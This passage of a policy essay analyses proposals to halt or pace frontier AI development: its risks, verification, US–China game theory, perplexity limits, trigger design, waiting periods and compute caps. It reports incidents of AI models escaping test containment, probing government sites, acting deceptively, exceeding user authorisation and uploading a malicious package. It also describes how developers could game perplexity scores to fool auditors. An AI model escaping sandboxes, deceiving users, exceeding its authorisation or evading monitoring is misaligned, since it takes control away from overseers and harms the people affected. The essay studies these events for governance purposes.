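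Developers who escape the halt also gain as algorithms improve. Carlsmith uses an older estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a halted leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A more recent estimate puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at sixfold each year, which would cut these times to about 15 and 31 months. These figures are close to a worst case, because they assume that the secret project has the newest algorithms and that the halt doesn't slow algorithmic progress. Even so, a halt that fails to cover 10% of compute is much less secure in its third year than in its first.

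### Moving abroad and losing a lead

Belrose expected a pause to shift research to less careful developers. Researchers who cared least about safety would join labs in countries without a pause, perhaps without emigrating, since they could use foreign computers remotely. Those countries' governments would invest more to overtake the countries that had paused. As they caught up, politicians in the paused countries would face pressure to lift the pause quickly, which would make a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely.

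*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* replies that fears of research moving to more permissive places have not come true for other technologies. That record is some evidence, but frontier AI is unusually valuable, and software is easy to send abroad. A researcher can also move to another country in a week, but getting chips is harder. A foreign lab needs tens of thousands of processors to train a frontier model, and the US and its allies largely control the supply chain, so they could slow the lab by refusing to export chips to it.

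China already has capable labs, so displacement matters less there than the loss of America's lead. In Gan's main scenario, China is six months behind the US but would need 12 months to catch up if the US halted. With as much compute as the US, it would need only 4.4 months. The scenario is invented, but it suggests that compute affects how long an American halt could last at least as much as the current gap between models.

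The effects of a slowdown depend on when it happens as well as how long it lasts. In Gan's model, two rules for American labs, a limit on monthly risk and a delay before labs use new models for research, make an American catastrophe less likely but a global one more likely. Both rules slow American labs mostly near the end of the 18 months, when a racing rival can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. Rules that reserve some compute for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly. A national halt would therefore do less harm if it came early, as long as it did not use up the whole lead.

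A halt now complicates the plan to save a lead and use it for safety work at the last moment. If the US can safely stand still for 12 months and uses six of them now, it may have little time left when researchers have a dangerous model to study. But it could also lose the months it saves, because Chinese labs may catch up anyway or an American lab with a lead may decide to keep it rather than pause. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, adds that governments might take so long to agree on a halt "as soon as possible" that AI would reach human level before it began. Campaigning for a halt now may therefore be a realistic way to get one by the stage at which others would prefer to pause.

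### Whether a failed halt would discredit the next one

Suppose governments halt AI development for a year, nothing bad happens, and investors lose a lot of money. Supporters would say that the halt had worked or that the danger lay further ahead. Opponents would say there had never been any danger, and neither side could prove its case. Carlsmith worries that badly timed or badly executed restraint could cause this kind of backlash and polarisation without making anyone safer.

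The 2023 letter is only a mild test of how a halt would affect later choices, because the halt it called for never happened. For years afterwards, critics used the letter to mock people who worried about AI, including many who had not wanted a pause. The organisers of the 2026 statement avoided the word "pause", which suggests that the letter did some lasting damage. But that damage did not stop more than a thousand lab employees, many of them senior, from asking in 2026 for the means to slow down. That year's frightening incidents influenced them more than the 2023 argument about GPT-4 did.

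OpenAI has since tried small halts of its own, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. In response to the cost of its halts, the company asked for shared limits rather than rejecting pauses. These halts lasted only weeks and did not crash the stock market, so they are weak evidence of how the public would react to a long one.

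A closer precedent is the halt in nuclear testing that the US, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb in history, and the US resumed testing within weeks. Less than two years later, the three governments signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. The moratorium had collapsed before that treaty, though Barnett cites it as one that later became a lasting ban. Its failure made Americans more suspicious of unverified promises, and the new treaty covered only tests that could be detected from outside the country conducting them.

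A failed halt is more likely to teach governments what the next agreement needs if they can see why it failed. If it ends because inspectors catch a cheater, governments would have reason to improve inspections. But if it ends because voters cannot see what it was for, they would have reason to avoid halts altogether. Governments could reduce that danger by publishing at the start what they hope to finish during the halt and what would count as failure.

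### Buying time

Supporters of an immediate halt argue that it would also create choices. Engineers could build verification devices while models stayed at their current level, so the devices would not have to keep up with new models. Officials would have time to learn from each incident before the next one happened, and safety researchers could study today's models without starting again every few months.

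Those benefits depend on how long the halt lasts. Alexander reports that the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, partly because most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next large training run anyway. AI companies now release new models much more often, so a six-month halt would interrupt more work than it would have in 2023, but many of the tools for a later halt would still not be ready.

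Fist's rough verification system would take about 12 months to set up, not counting negotiations. In Gan's main scenario, China would need the same amount of time to catch up with the US. If both figures are right, an American halt could last just long enough to build the system, but the US would have no lead left when it was ready. MIRI estimates that China would catch up in about six months, in which case the system would be ready about six months after the US lost its lead.

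The US could make up some of this difference by starting to build the system before the halt. After six months of preparation, it could finish the remaining work during a six-month halt. It could also slow development rather than halt it, which would use up its lead more slowly. Either option would mean doing some of the preparation first, as people who favour building capacity recommend. If China joined the halt, the lead would matter much less, so the strongest argument for an American halt is that it might persuade China to join.

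### Showing China that a deal is possible

Lifland wants the US to pause AI research now partly to "signal seriousness to China". American officials could promise in private that they would slow down if China did, but Chinese officials would have reason to suspect a trick. A halt is more convincing because the US would have to give something up.

Carlsmith's example of two countries, with extinction risks of 50% for building superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does and 10% if both go slowly, shows what such a signal could change. Suppose China's leaders value a world that China leads at 1, one that the US leads at 0.5, a shared one at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to win. The average value of each outcome for China is then:

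| | The US goes slowly | The US rushes |
|---|---|---|
| China goes slowly | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| China rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

With the invented values used here, China does better by going slowly if its leaders think there is more than a 46% chance that the US will too. If an American halt raised their estimate from 20% to 60%, going slowly would become their best choice. The example shows that a halt could matter even if it didn't fully convince anyone. Carlsmith also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in such a game, since each side rushes if it assumes that the other will.

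If China's leaders don't believe in the danger, they gain more by rushing whatever the United States does, and an American halt only makes it easier for them to win. They might take the halt as evidence that American experts are frightened, but they might also see it as a reaction to an election, a falling stock market or an embarrassing accident.

China would have to be able to verify a US halt. A data centre that serves customers looks much like one that trains models, so an announcement alone would be weak evidence. The US could invite Chinese inspectors, or let a third country check some sites, before asking for the same in return. American officials would dislike this, but an offer to accept inspection first would be hard to dismiss as marketing.

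A halt might reassure China in another way. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that rivals may become more likely to take extreme action to prevent American AI if they see it as a severe enough threat, and that the US could lower this risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten them. Their argument is about how the US would use AI, not whether it keeps developing it. A country that halted research but kept deploying its existing models for military purposes would not reassure its rivals.

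Finally, China could benefit from negotiating without reaching an agreement, since its labs could keep working while American labs were halted. The threat to resume development works only if the US still has its lead when it recognises that the talks have failed. The US could announce at the start that the halt will end after, say, four months unless China has taken a specific step, such as admitting inspectors to a few large data centres. An unreasonable deadline would look like a pretext for restarting, but without any deadline China would have a reason to delay.

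### Designing a halt that leaves choices open

Most of the harms that critics describe have a known remedy. The difficulty is that a remedy for one can make another worse.

| Design choice | Harm it reduces | Harm it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Include chip production | Overhang | Backlash, because more people lose money |
| End on a fixed date | A halt that never ends | Overhang, because companies can stockpile chips for that date |
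| End only when developers can prove safety | An unsafe restart | A halt that never ends, if nobody can provide the proof |
| Require every major country to join | Lost leads and work moving abroad | Delay before the halt starts, and vetoes over when it ends |
| Restart in stages | A sudden jump in capability | Evasion, because developers have to obey limits for longer |

To address the worry about overhang, PauseAI proposes stopping work on better hardware and keeping the pause in place until developers can build provably safe AI. This would prevent a sudden unsafe restart, but Barnett expected this kind of standard to make a halt indefinite. PauseAI would also allow some approved training runs, which might help researchers meet the standard if someone could judge those runs safe.

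The design that avoids most of the harms is an international halt that covers chips, expires after a year or two unless its members renew it, and ends with a gradual increase in permitted compute. Nobody could start it in December 2026, because the necessary inspectors, equipment and agreement with China don't exist. The US could immediately do something much smaller, perhaps a three-month halt by its leading labs with a published end date and an invitation to China.

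On Gan's assumptions, the labs' compute would grow by about 40% in those three months, and their research would be about 19% faster when it restarted. If they then worked at full speed, the halt would delay the most capable AI by about one month. It would also use up a quarter of a 12-month margin over China, or half of a six-month one. One month is too little time to build much, so the halt would be worth doing mainly if China were likely to respond, or if the labs agreed beforehand to restart slowly.

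## Whether a prepared power to halt would be used, left idle or abused

A government that could halt AI development within ten days would still have to decide to do it. Officials might never find the evidence conclusive, or they might find a halt too expensive once it was due. They might also use the power for something other than safety.

### Vague triggers

Anthropic's early reputation for restraint rested partly on a promise it never formally made. According to *claude 3 5 sonnet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Dario Amodei gave the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, readers asked whether it had broken that promise. A comment under the post suggested that Anthropic might have an internal definition of "meaningfully" that allowed the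 release.

Vague triggers for a halt tend not to be invoked because somebody has to declare that they have been met, and that person usually works for the company that would have to stop. AI also improves in small steps, so the newest model rarely looks much more dangerous than the one before it. Amodei promised in November that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He may well mean it, but this trigger is also vague, and outsiders cannot tell when it has been met.

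Better evidence may not settle whether the condition for a halt has been met. The most discussed trigger is probably AI speeding up AI research. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR studied this at Anthropic, with far more access than outsiders usually get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still describes much of the confidential evidence as having "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant. If a law required a halt once AI "dramatically" accelerated research, these researchers could argue in good faith for months about whether it had.

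### Perplexity as a precise trigger

Companies try to avoid this in their safety frameworks by naming dangerous capabilities in advance and tying them to tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test, in which novices carry out a simulated part of a biological attack with and without a model's help. Tests like this are slow, and each covers one danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants a number that tracks overall capability.

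Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If it gave the *N* tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_N)/*N*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models score lower. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

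Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross them until people could better understand and monitor AI. Unlike a limit on compute, a perplexity limit does not loosen as researchers find more efficient ways to pretrain models.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, including that it misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) give general capability scores for four OpenAI models.

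| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | About the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

OpenAI's graph makes the problem look worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If the labs had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's perplexity, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and little else at OpenAI until late 2025. It would matter more now, because OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

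Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress such a limit would allow. Reasoning models with public weights, when built on base models of equal perplexity, improved 52% as fast as the best public models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A limit would therefore slow AI progress by at most half, rather than halt it. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading labs under a real limit. They would have only the later stages of training left to improve, so their figure could be well above 52%.

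Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily make the score worse without making the model worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that gave zero probability to any word containing the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a model altered to give 2% of correct tokens a probability a thousand times too low, which would raise a perplexity of 8 to about 9.2. To catch this, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. Even honest developers' scores would be hard to compare, because developers split text into tokens differently.

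The remaining objection is that a limit could make AI more dangerous. If labs could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic's models practise tasks in thousands of environments, and the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. This is the most serious of the three objections, because a limit that misses half of progress can still be useful, but perhaps not if it moves research towards that riskier half.

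Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticism but still support the limit. They think companies would probably notice blatant cheating and could amend the standard, and that starting with an incomplete limit makes it easier to add others. They also want to restrict research into better pretraining methods, so that unused ideas don't build up. Pachocki had already listed several of the faults himself, including that the limit does not account for later training.

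Kaplan would also measure a model's overall ability after training, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. These measures are closer to what people fear, but some have the same vagueness that METR encountered.

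Using several measures makes cheating harder but also causes more false alarms. If four measures each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in any quarter, and any one of them can start a halt, a needless halt would begin in about 19% of quarters. Requiring two alarms cuts this to 1.4%, but a developer could then avoid a halt by gaming three of the four measures. It seems better to let any alarm start a short halt and an outside review, and to require more evidence for a long halt.

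### Promises that lose their appeal

A good trigger only helps if people act on it. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a government that announces it will not protect houses on a flood plain, to keep people from building there. But people know that if they build anyway, the government will want to protect them. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because whoever made it will no longer want to carry it out when the time comes.

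Promises to halt AI can fail in the same way. Suppose a company gains public trust worth 2 units by promising to halt if a trigger occurs. It puts the chance of the trigger at 10% and would lose 15 units by halting, so the promise has an expected loss of 1.5 and is worth making. Once the trigger occurs, the company would lose 15 by halting but only, say, 5 in reputation by breaking the promise, so it breaks the promise. It might lose even less by rewriting the promise a few months earlier, when fewer people are paying attention and the loss of reputation is only 1.

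If a law added a fine of 12 for breaking the promise, halting would become cheaper, so the company would halt and never pay the fine. The promise would still have an expected cost of only 1.5, and the public would have a reason to believe it. A company that intends to keep its word should therefore welcome a penalty, at least if it trusts whoever decides whether the trigger has occurred. The law would also have to cover rewriting the promise, perhaps by delaying any weaker version by a year.

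### Automatic triggers, outside deciders and defaults

An automatic trigger gives nobody the chance to back out, but it is hard to build, as OpenAI found in September. On 20 September, an agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the filtering of its test environment and reached a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received the alert three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. In July it had taken a week. But the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Automatic systems need drills too, and people still have to be ready to act when the systems fail.

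An outside decider has less to lose from a halt than the company does, but much depends on the terms it works under, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions mattered. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is good, and the arrangement is a reasonable way to inform the public, but readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR could not have ordered Anthropic to stop. An outside body with power over a halt would need to see everything, keep its access even if the company disliked its findings, and publish its decision with as many reasons as possible. Pachocki's proposal does not include such a body.

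The last remedy is to make a halt continue until somebody lifts it. OpenAI and Anthropic chose opposite defaults this autumn. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards, so its pause would continue if nobody did anything. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the release of its latest frontier model by six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, but it will end if he does nothing.

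Defaults matter more when several parties have to agree. Suppose the US and China review a halt every three months, and each has a 70% chance of wanting to continue it, independently of the other.

| Rule | Halt survives one review | Halt survives a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree to renew it | 49% | 6% |
| Both must agree to lift it | 91% | 69% |

The two governments hold the same views in both rows. Making a halt hard to lift also makes a mistaken halt hard to lift, so a sensible compromise would be for the halt to continue through each quarterly review but expire after two years unless both governments renew it.

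### How companies have rewritten their halting clauses

The record of written promises is poor. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) lists further versions that took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July, on average about five weeks apart. The company publishes a marked-up copy of each revision, and frequent changes are understandable when the technology moves this fast, but a policy that is revised every few weeks cannot bind anybody for long.

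The hardest test of OpenAI's clause came in July, when, Nolan reports, several outside safety experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have crossed the company's "critical" threshold. OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of the month, but it had shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved, which it said it had never planned to release. In August, it judged that Astra might have reached the threshold and paused a large training run, but it also began rewriting the rules. The threshold therefore had some effect, though OpenAI decided when it applied and what should follow.

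### What companies and officials halted in 2026

Companies and officials were readier to stop things than the history of their written promises would suggest.

| Who acted | What they held back | Evidence | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials, mid-2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The models' capabilities | Several weeks |
| US officials, mid-2026 | Full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Capabilities like those of the restricted Anthropic models | Until OpenAI split access into tiers |
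| OpenAI, July | Some model development | The Hugging Face attack | Two months at most |
| OpenAI, 25 September | Training and testing of its latest models, and their use of tools | The escape on 20 September | Until it was confident of new safeguards |
| OpenAI, late September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Permanently; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
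| Anthropic, 30 November | General release of its latest model | A need for better safeguards against unauthorised hacking | Six weeks, or longer |

OpenAI's September pause covered only internal work, so customers could still use ChatGPT. It came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI considered the model's escape less serious than earlier incidents, but it abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one with more alignment work. The model had escaped even though the old run already penalised it for doing so. Abandoning an expensive run is good evidence that the pause was more than publicity.

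It was also OpenAI's second pause in three months. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI had wrongly decided in the summer that it was safe to resume. This is the best argument in the record for giving someone other than the developer a say in when a halt ends.

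GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test stopping a product. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model, and that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it did not meet OpenAI's alignment standards. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to what users had authorised. The conditions for stopping were nearly ideal, because OpenAI had the results before release and could offer customers another model within two months, whereas a halt to all frontier training would leave no such replacement.

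Anthropic's smaller halts followed its own incidents. After reviewing more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, it disclosed three cases in which its models had reached real computers because of badly configured networks. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Two companies had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, freezing some of its reinforcement-learning environments and pausing non-essential training.

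US officials held back three models that summer with little explanation. But in September, after agreeing with China's president to share information on AI dangers, President Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes". The same administration can evidently hold back a particular model while rejecting a slowdown. Officials might therefore be more willing to use a prepared power against a specific, demonstrated capability than against AI progress in general.

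These cases suggest that the chance of somebody using a power to halt is well above zero. They are much weaker evidence about a halt of the whole frontier. Each halt covered one company or one model and ended when the party that imposed it was ready. Nobody forced a lab to stop training or had to persuade a rival to stop too.

### Whether preparing is a substitute for restraint

Critics of the July statement suspect that building the means to halt AI is too convenient for the companies, which can look responsible, let taxpayers pay for the tools, and keep training in the meantime. The objection is common enough that a Future of Life Institute podcast episode with Charlie Bullock, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, has a chapter called "Industry convenience concerns".

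The usual reply is that companies need tools for halting before they can hold back, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. A long halt that includes competitors does require such tools. But their absence is a weaker excuse for a company to do nothing alone, since OpenAI has paused twice without them.

Both sides could be right, because a company may support a tool for selfish reasons and the tool may still be necessary. Whether preparing makes a halt less likely overall matters more than the company's motives. In the earlier model's weak case, a halt with today's tools had a 30% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and preparation had about a 17% chance. Leaving aside the downsides of the halts themselves, a campaign for preparation that destroyed any chance of an immediate halt would still be worthwhile if that chance had been below 56% (0.168/0.3),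 and few people would have put it that high.

But that calculation assumes an even chance that governments will use the tools once they are ready. If preparation is mainly a way to put off the decision, the chance might be 10%. The 56% then falls to about 11%, and some campaigners might reasonably think their chance of getting an immediate halt is higher. The charge of substitution is therefore mostly a claim that nobody intends to use the tools, and companies' conduct can provide evidence for or against that claim.

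| What to watch | If preparation is a substitute | If preparation is a precondition |
|---|---|---|
| A bill that lets officials stop a training run | Companies lobby to weaken it | Companies help to pass it |
| A verification tool that is ready to use | Companies ask for a better one first | Companies install it and let others test it |
| Commitments to slow down | They have no dates, numbers or outside judge | They have all of these |
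| Modest restraints that need no new tools | Companies wait for the tools anyway | Companies adopt them now |

The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI published perplexity figures that help its competitors, and both companies have held back models they could have sold. But OpenAI's president is a major donor to the campaign to override state AI laws, and delaying a release doesn't by itself slow research, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one.

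Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That framework will be a better test of the charge of substitution. The charge will look much weaker if Anthropic specifies a measure, a limit and somebody outside the company who decides when it has reached that limit, but the critics will have a point if Anthropic only calls for further study.

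Larsen and colleagues similarly worry, in discussing perplexity, that a weak standard might crowd out better ones, but they think the benefit of having any real standard probably outweighs this. That seems right for a limit that slows AI development. It is less clear for a statement or a working group, which can use up political attention without slowing development.

### Who could abuse the power

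MIRI thinks, with good reason, that an off switch carries little authoritarian risk. A government that can only stop AI development gains no new weapon or means of surveillance, and it gives up the more powerful AI that a dictator would want. An off switch looks fairly safe compared with a national project to build superintelligence first, which would give a few people control of the most powerful technology in history.

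Carlsmith is more worried, because he thinks many forms of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development, especially if they left room for safety research and for approving further progress. MIRI's claim is most convincing for a power that can only stop development, which Carlsmith calls "red-lighting". Once an authority can also approve the next step, which he calls "green-lighting", it can decide who gets to build the most powerful AI, and developers will compete for its favour. Carlsmith thinks a good system would probably need green-lighting too, because a halt without it has no orderly way to end.

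A power that can only halt development can also be abused. An official could halt a company that had criticised the president and leave its rival alone. The 2026 interventions were not necessarily abuses of this kind, but so few rules had been published that a company would have struggled to prove unfair treatment. Inspectors could steal secrets. A large company might also support a limit that it had already exceeded but its competitors had not. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power", which is a reason to check whether any proposed limit would leave one company permanently ahead.

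One safeguard is to write the order in general terms, so that it applies to everyone above a threshold and officials cannot pick a target. Another is to divide the decision among several bodies. Suppose that three of them, perhaps a technical regulator, a court and a committee of legislators, vote independently on each halt. Suppose also that each votes for a halt 90% of the time when the danger is real, and 10% of the time when officials want it for political reasons.

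| Votes needed | Chance of a halt when the danger is real | Chance of a halt for political reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring votes from two of the three bodies, rather than one, prevents nine-tenths of political halts and very few necessary ones. Requiring all three would leave the power idle in more than a quarter of real emergencies. These figures assume that the bodies vote independently. If one president appoints all three, they may vote together, and the chance of a political halt could stay near 10% or rise well above it.

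A vote also takes time, so a single official could be allowed to stop work for a few days while the three bodies met. The official would have to publish the reasons, and the order would lapse without the bodies' approval. A company would have to obey the order before challenging it in court, because a lawsuit could outlast the emergency. The company could claim compensation if officials had acted in bad faith.

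Military projects are the hardest case, because officials will want to exempt them and secrecy makes them difficult to inspect. But if a government halted private companies and kept its own laboratories running, it would soon have the only frontier AI in the country, which is the concentration of power that Carlsmith fears. An international agreement might protect a country's citizens from their own government better than a national law could, because domestic courts and legislators often defer to the military, while foreign inspectors would have strong reasons not to.

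## Small restraints that also build the means for larger ones

Some measures slow AI development slightly now and make companies practise things that a halt would require, such as keeping a finished model out of use or letting outsiders check how their chips are used. The AI Futures Project has done much of the detailed work on these measures, although it wants a pause as soon as possible. A week after the signatories of the July statement asked for new tools, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could already make American companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation", though preparation would make the slowdown more effective and less costly. The two positions are compatible, because the signatories wanted tools that would cover the whole frontier, including China, while an American law would need only American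 auditors.

### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a developer can finish a new model but cannot immediately use it to build a better one. Amodei calls this "a control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a government agency lengthen this substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which Amodei describes as an experiment that may get longer. The trial began weeks after the company said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

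Researchers keep working during the wait, but with an older model. Suppose each new model takes eight months of research at today's speed and doubles that speed once researchers can use it.

| Model | Finished without a wait | Finished with a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | Month 8 | Month 8 |
| Second | Month 12 | Month 13 |
| Third | Month 14 | Month 16 |
| Fourth | Month 15 | Month 18 |

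Each two-month wait causes only a one-month delay, because researchers can still use the previous model. By the fourth model, these delays add up to three months.

Those numbers are invented. The AI Futures Project has a much more detailed model of how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland reports that in this model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid acceleration, delays the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks.

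Lifland warns that these medians come from very wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every model improvement, however small, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. By these estimates, the proposal falls far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September, though they don't independently confirm Lifland's figures because they come from the same model. If every 60 days of waiting gained 126 days, a one-year delay would require a wait of about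 174 days, and probably more, because the 60-day wait gained less per day than the 14-day wait. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests six months as a stopgap, and Lifland and colleagues suggested nine months in August.

A waiting period is hard to check. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would have to confirm that none of a company's internal work uses the restricted model. They would also have to check that the company wasn't doing research with the version it sells to customers, or with a rival's newer model. And they would have to account for all the company's chips, since it could run the model on undeclared ones. An authority that could do all this for 14 days would know much of what it needs to know to take a dangerous model out of use, but only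 Anthropic will learn from the trial if nobody outside the company checks it.

### Delayed training runs

Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by six weeks, from November to January. The delay applies to training, though several headlines called it a delayed release. No incident prompted it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic wants the time to make the models' weights harder to steal and to improve the models' alignment. Separately, Constantin reports, the company is holding back general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse.

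Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's median estimate is that it will delay the technology itself by only 2 to 3 days. Both can be right, since a company that starts later can give its rivals a valuable head start while barely changing when the technology arrives. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders of the teams that build its models, to safety and security work, which might slow its research more than the later start does.

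Delaying only training also lets unused algorithms accumulate, and Lifland points out that a rival might steal them before the next training run starts.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, from a wider kind. Its earlier freeze on some training environments was internal. The company told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems where it tests models. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a popular commentator on AI, who wondered if the summer's pauses were a success for the July statement but wanted the next pause to come before an incident. The November delay is an improvement by that standard.

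An outside authority would learn little from such a delay unless it could see how the company decides to start again. Anthropic could use its January decision to practice ending a halt by publishing what it has to finish before starting again and letting outsiders judge whether it has finished.

### Caps on research compute

A cap limits the share of its compute that a company may use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which that share falls from 64% to 19%. The share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for research that doesn't improve capabilities, such as safety work, rises from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments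 to use it to set up something more durable.

Gan's assumptions about compute, from a different model, give a similar answer. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, cutting the research share from 64% to 15% multiplies the speed by √(15/64), or about 0.48. If the company's total compute quadruples every year, development that would have taken 18 months then takes about 27.

After a year of that growth, 15% of the company's compute would be almost as much as 64% is now. A 15% cap would therefore set research compute back by about a year and then let it grow as fast as before. Westover suggests limiting research compute to a share of what companies spent on compute at the end of 2026, so that the limit would not grow with their data centres.

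Any such estimate depends on how much researchers need compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves out the possibility of a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. A cap might achieve much less in that case. One finding in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* favours caps. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required doubled each year, so a fixed limit would block more of them over time.

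To verify a cap, a company would log every job on its chips and classify it by purpose. Any job that improved capabilities at all would count against the cap, even if it also helped safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe about 30 of the projects it hadn't counted against the cap, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the uncounted compute were really used for capability research, the chance that the 30 projects would include at least one disguised capability project is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. At one fiftieth, the chance falls to 45%, and in either case someone would still have to recognise the disguised project.

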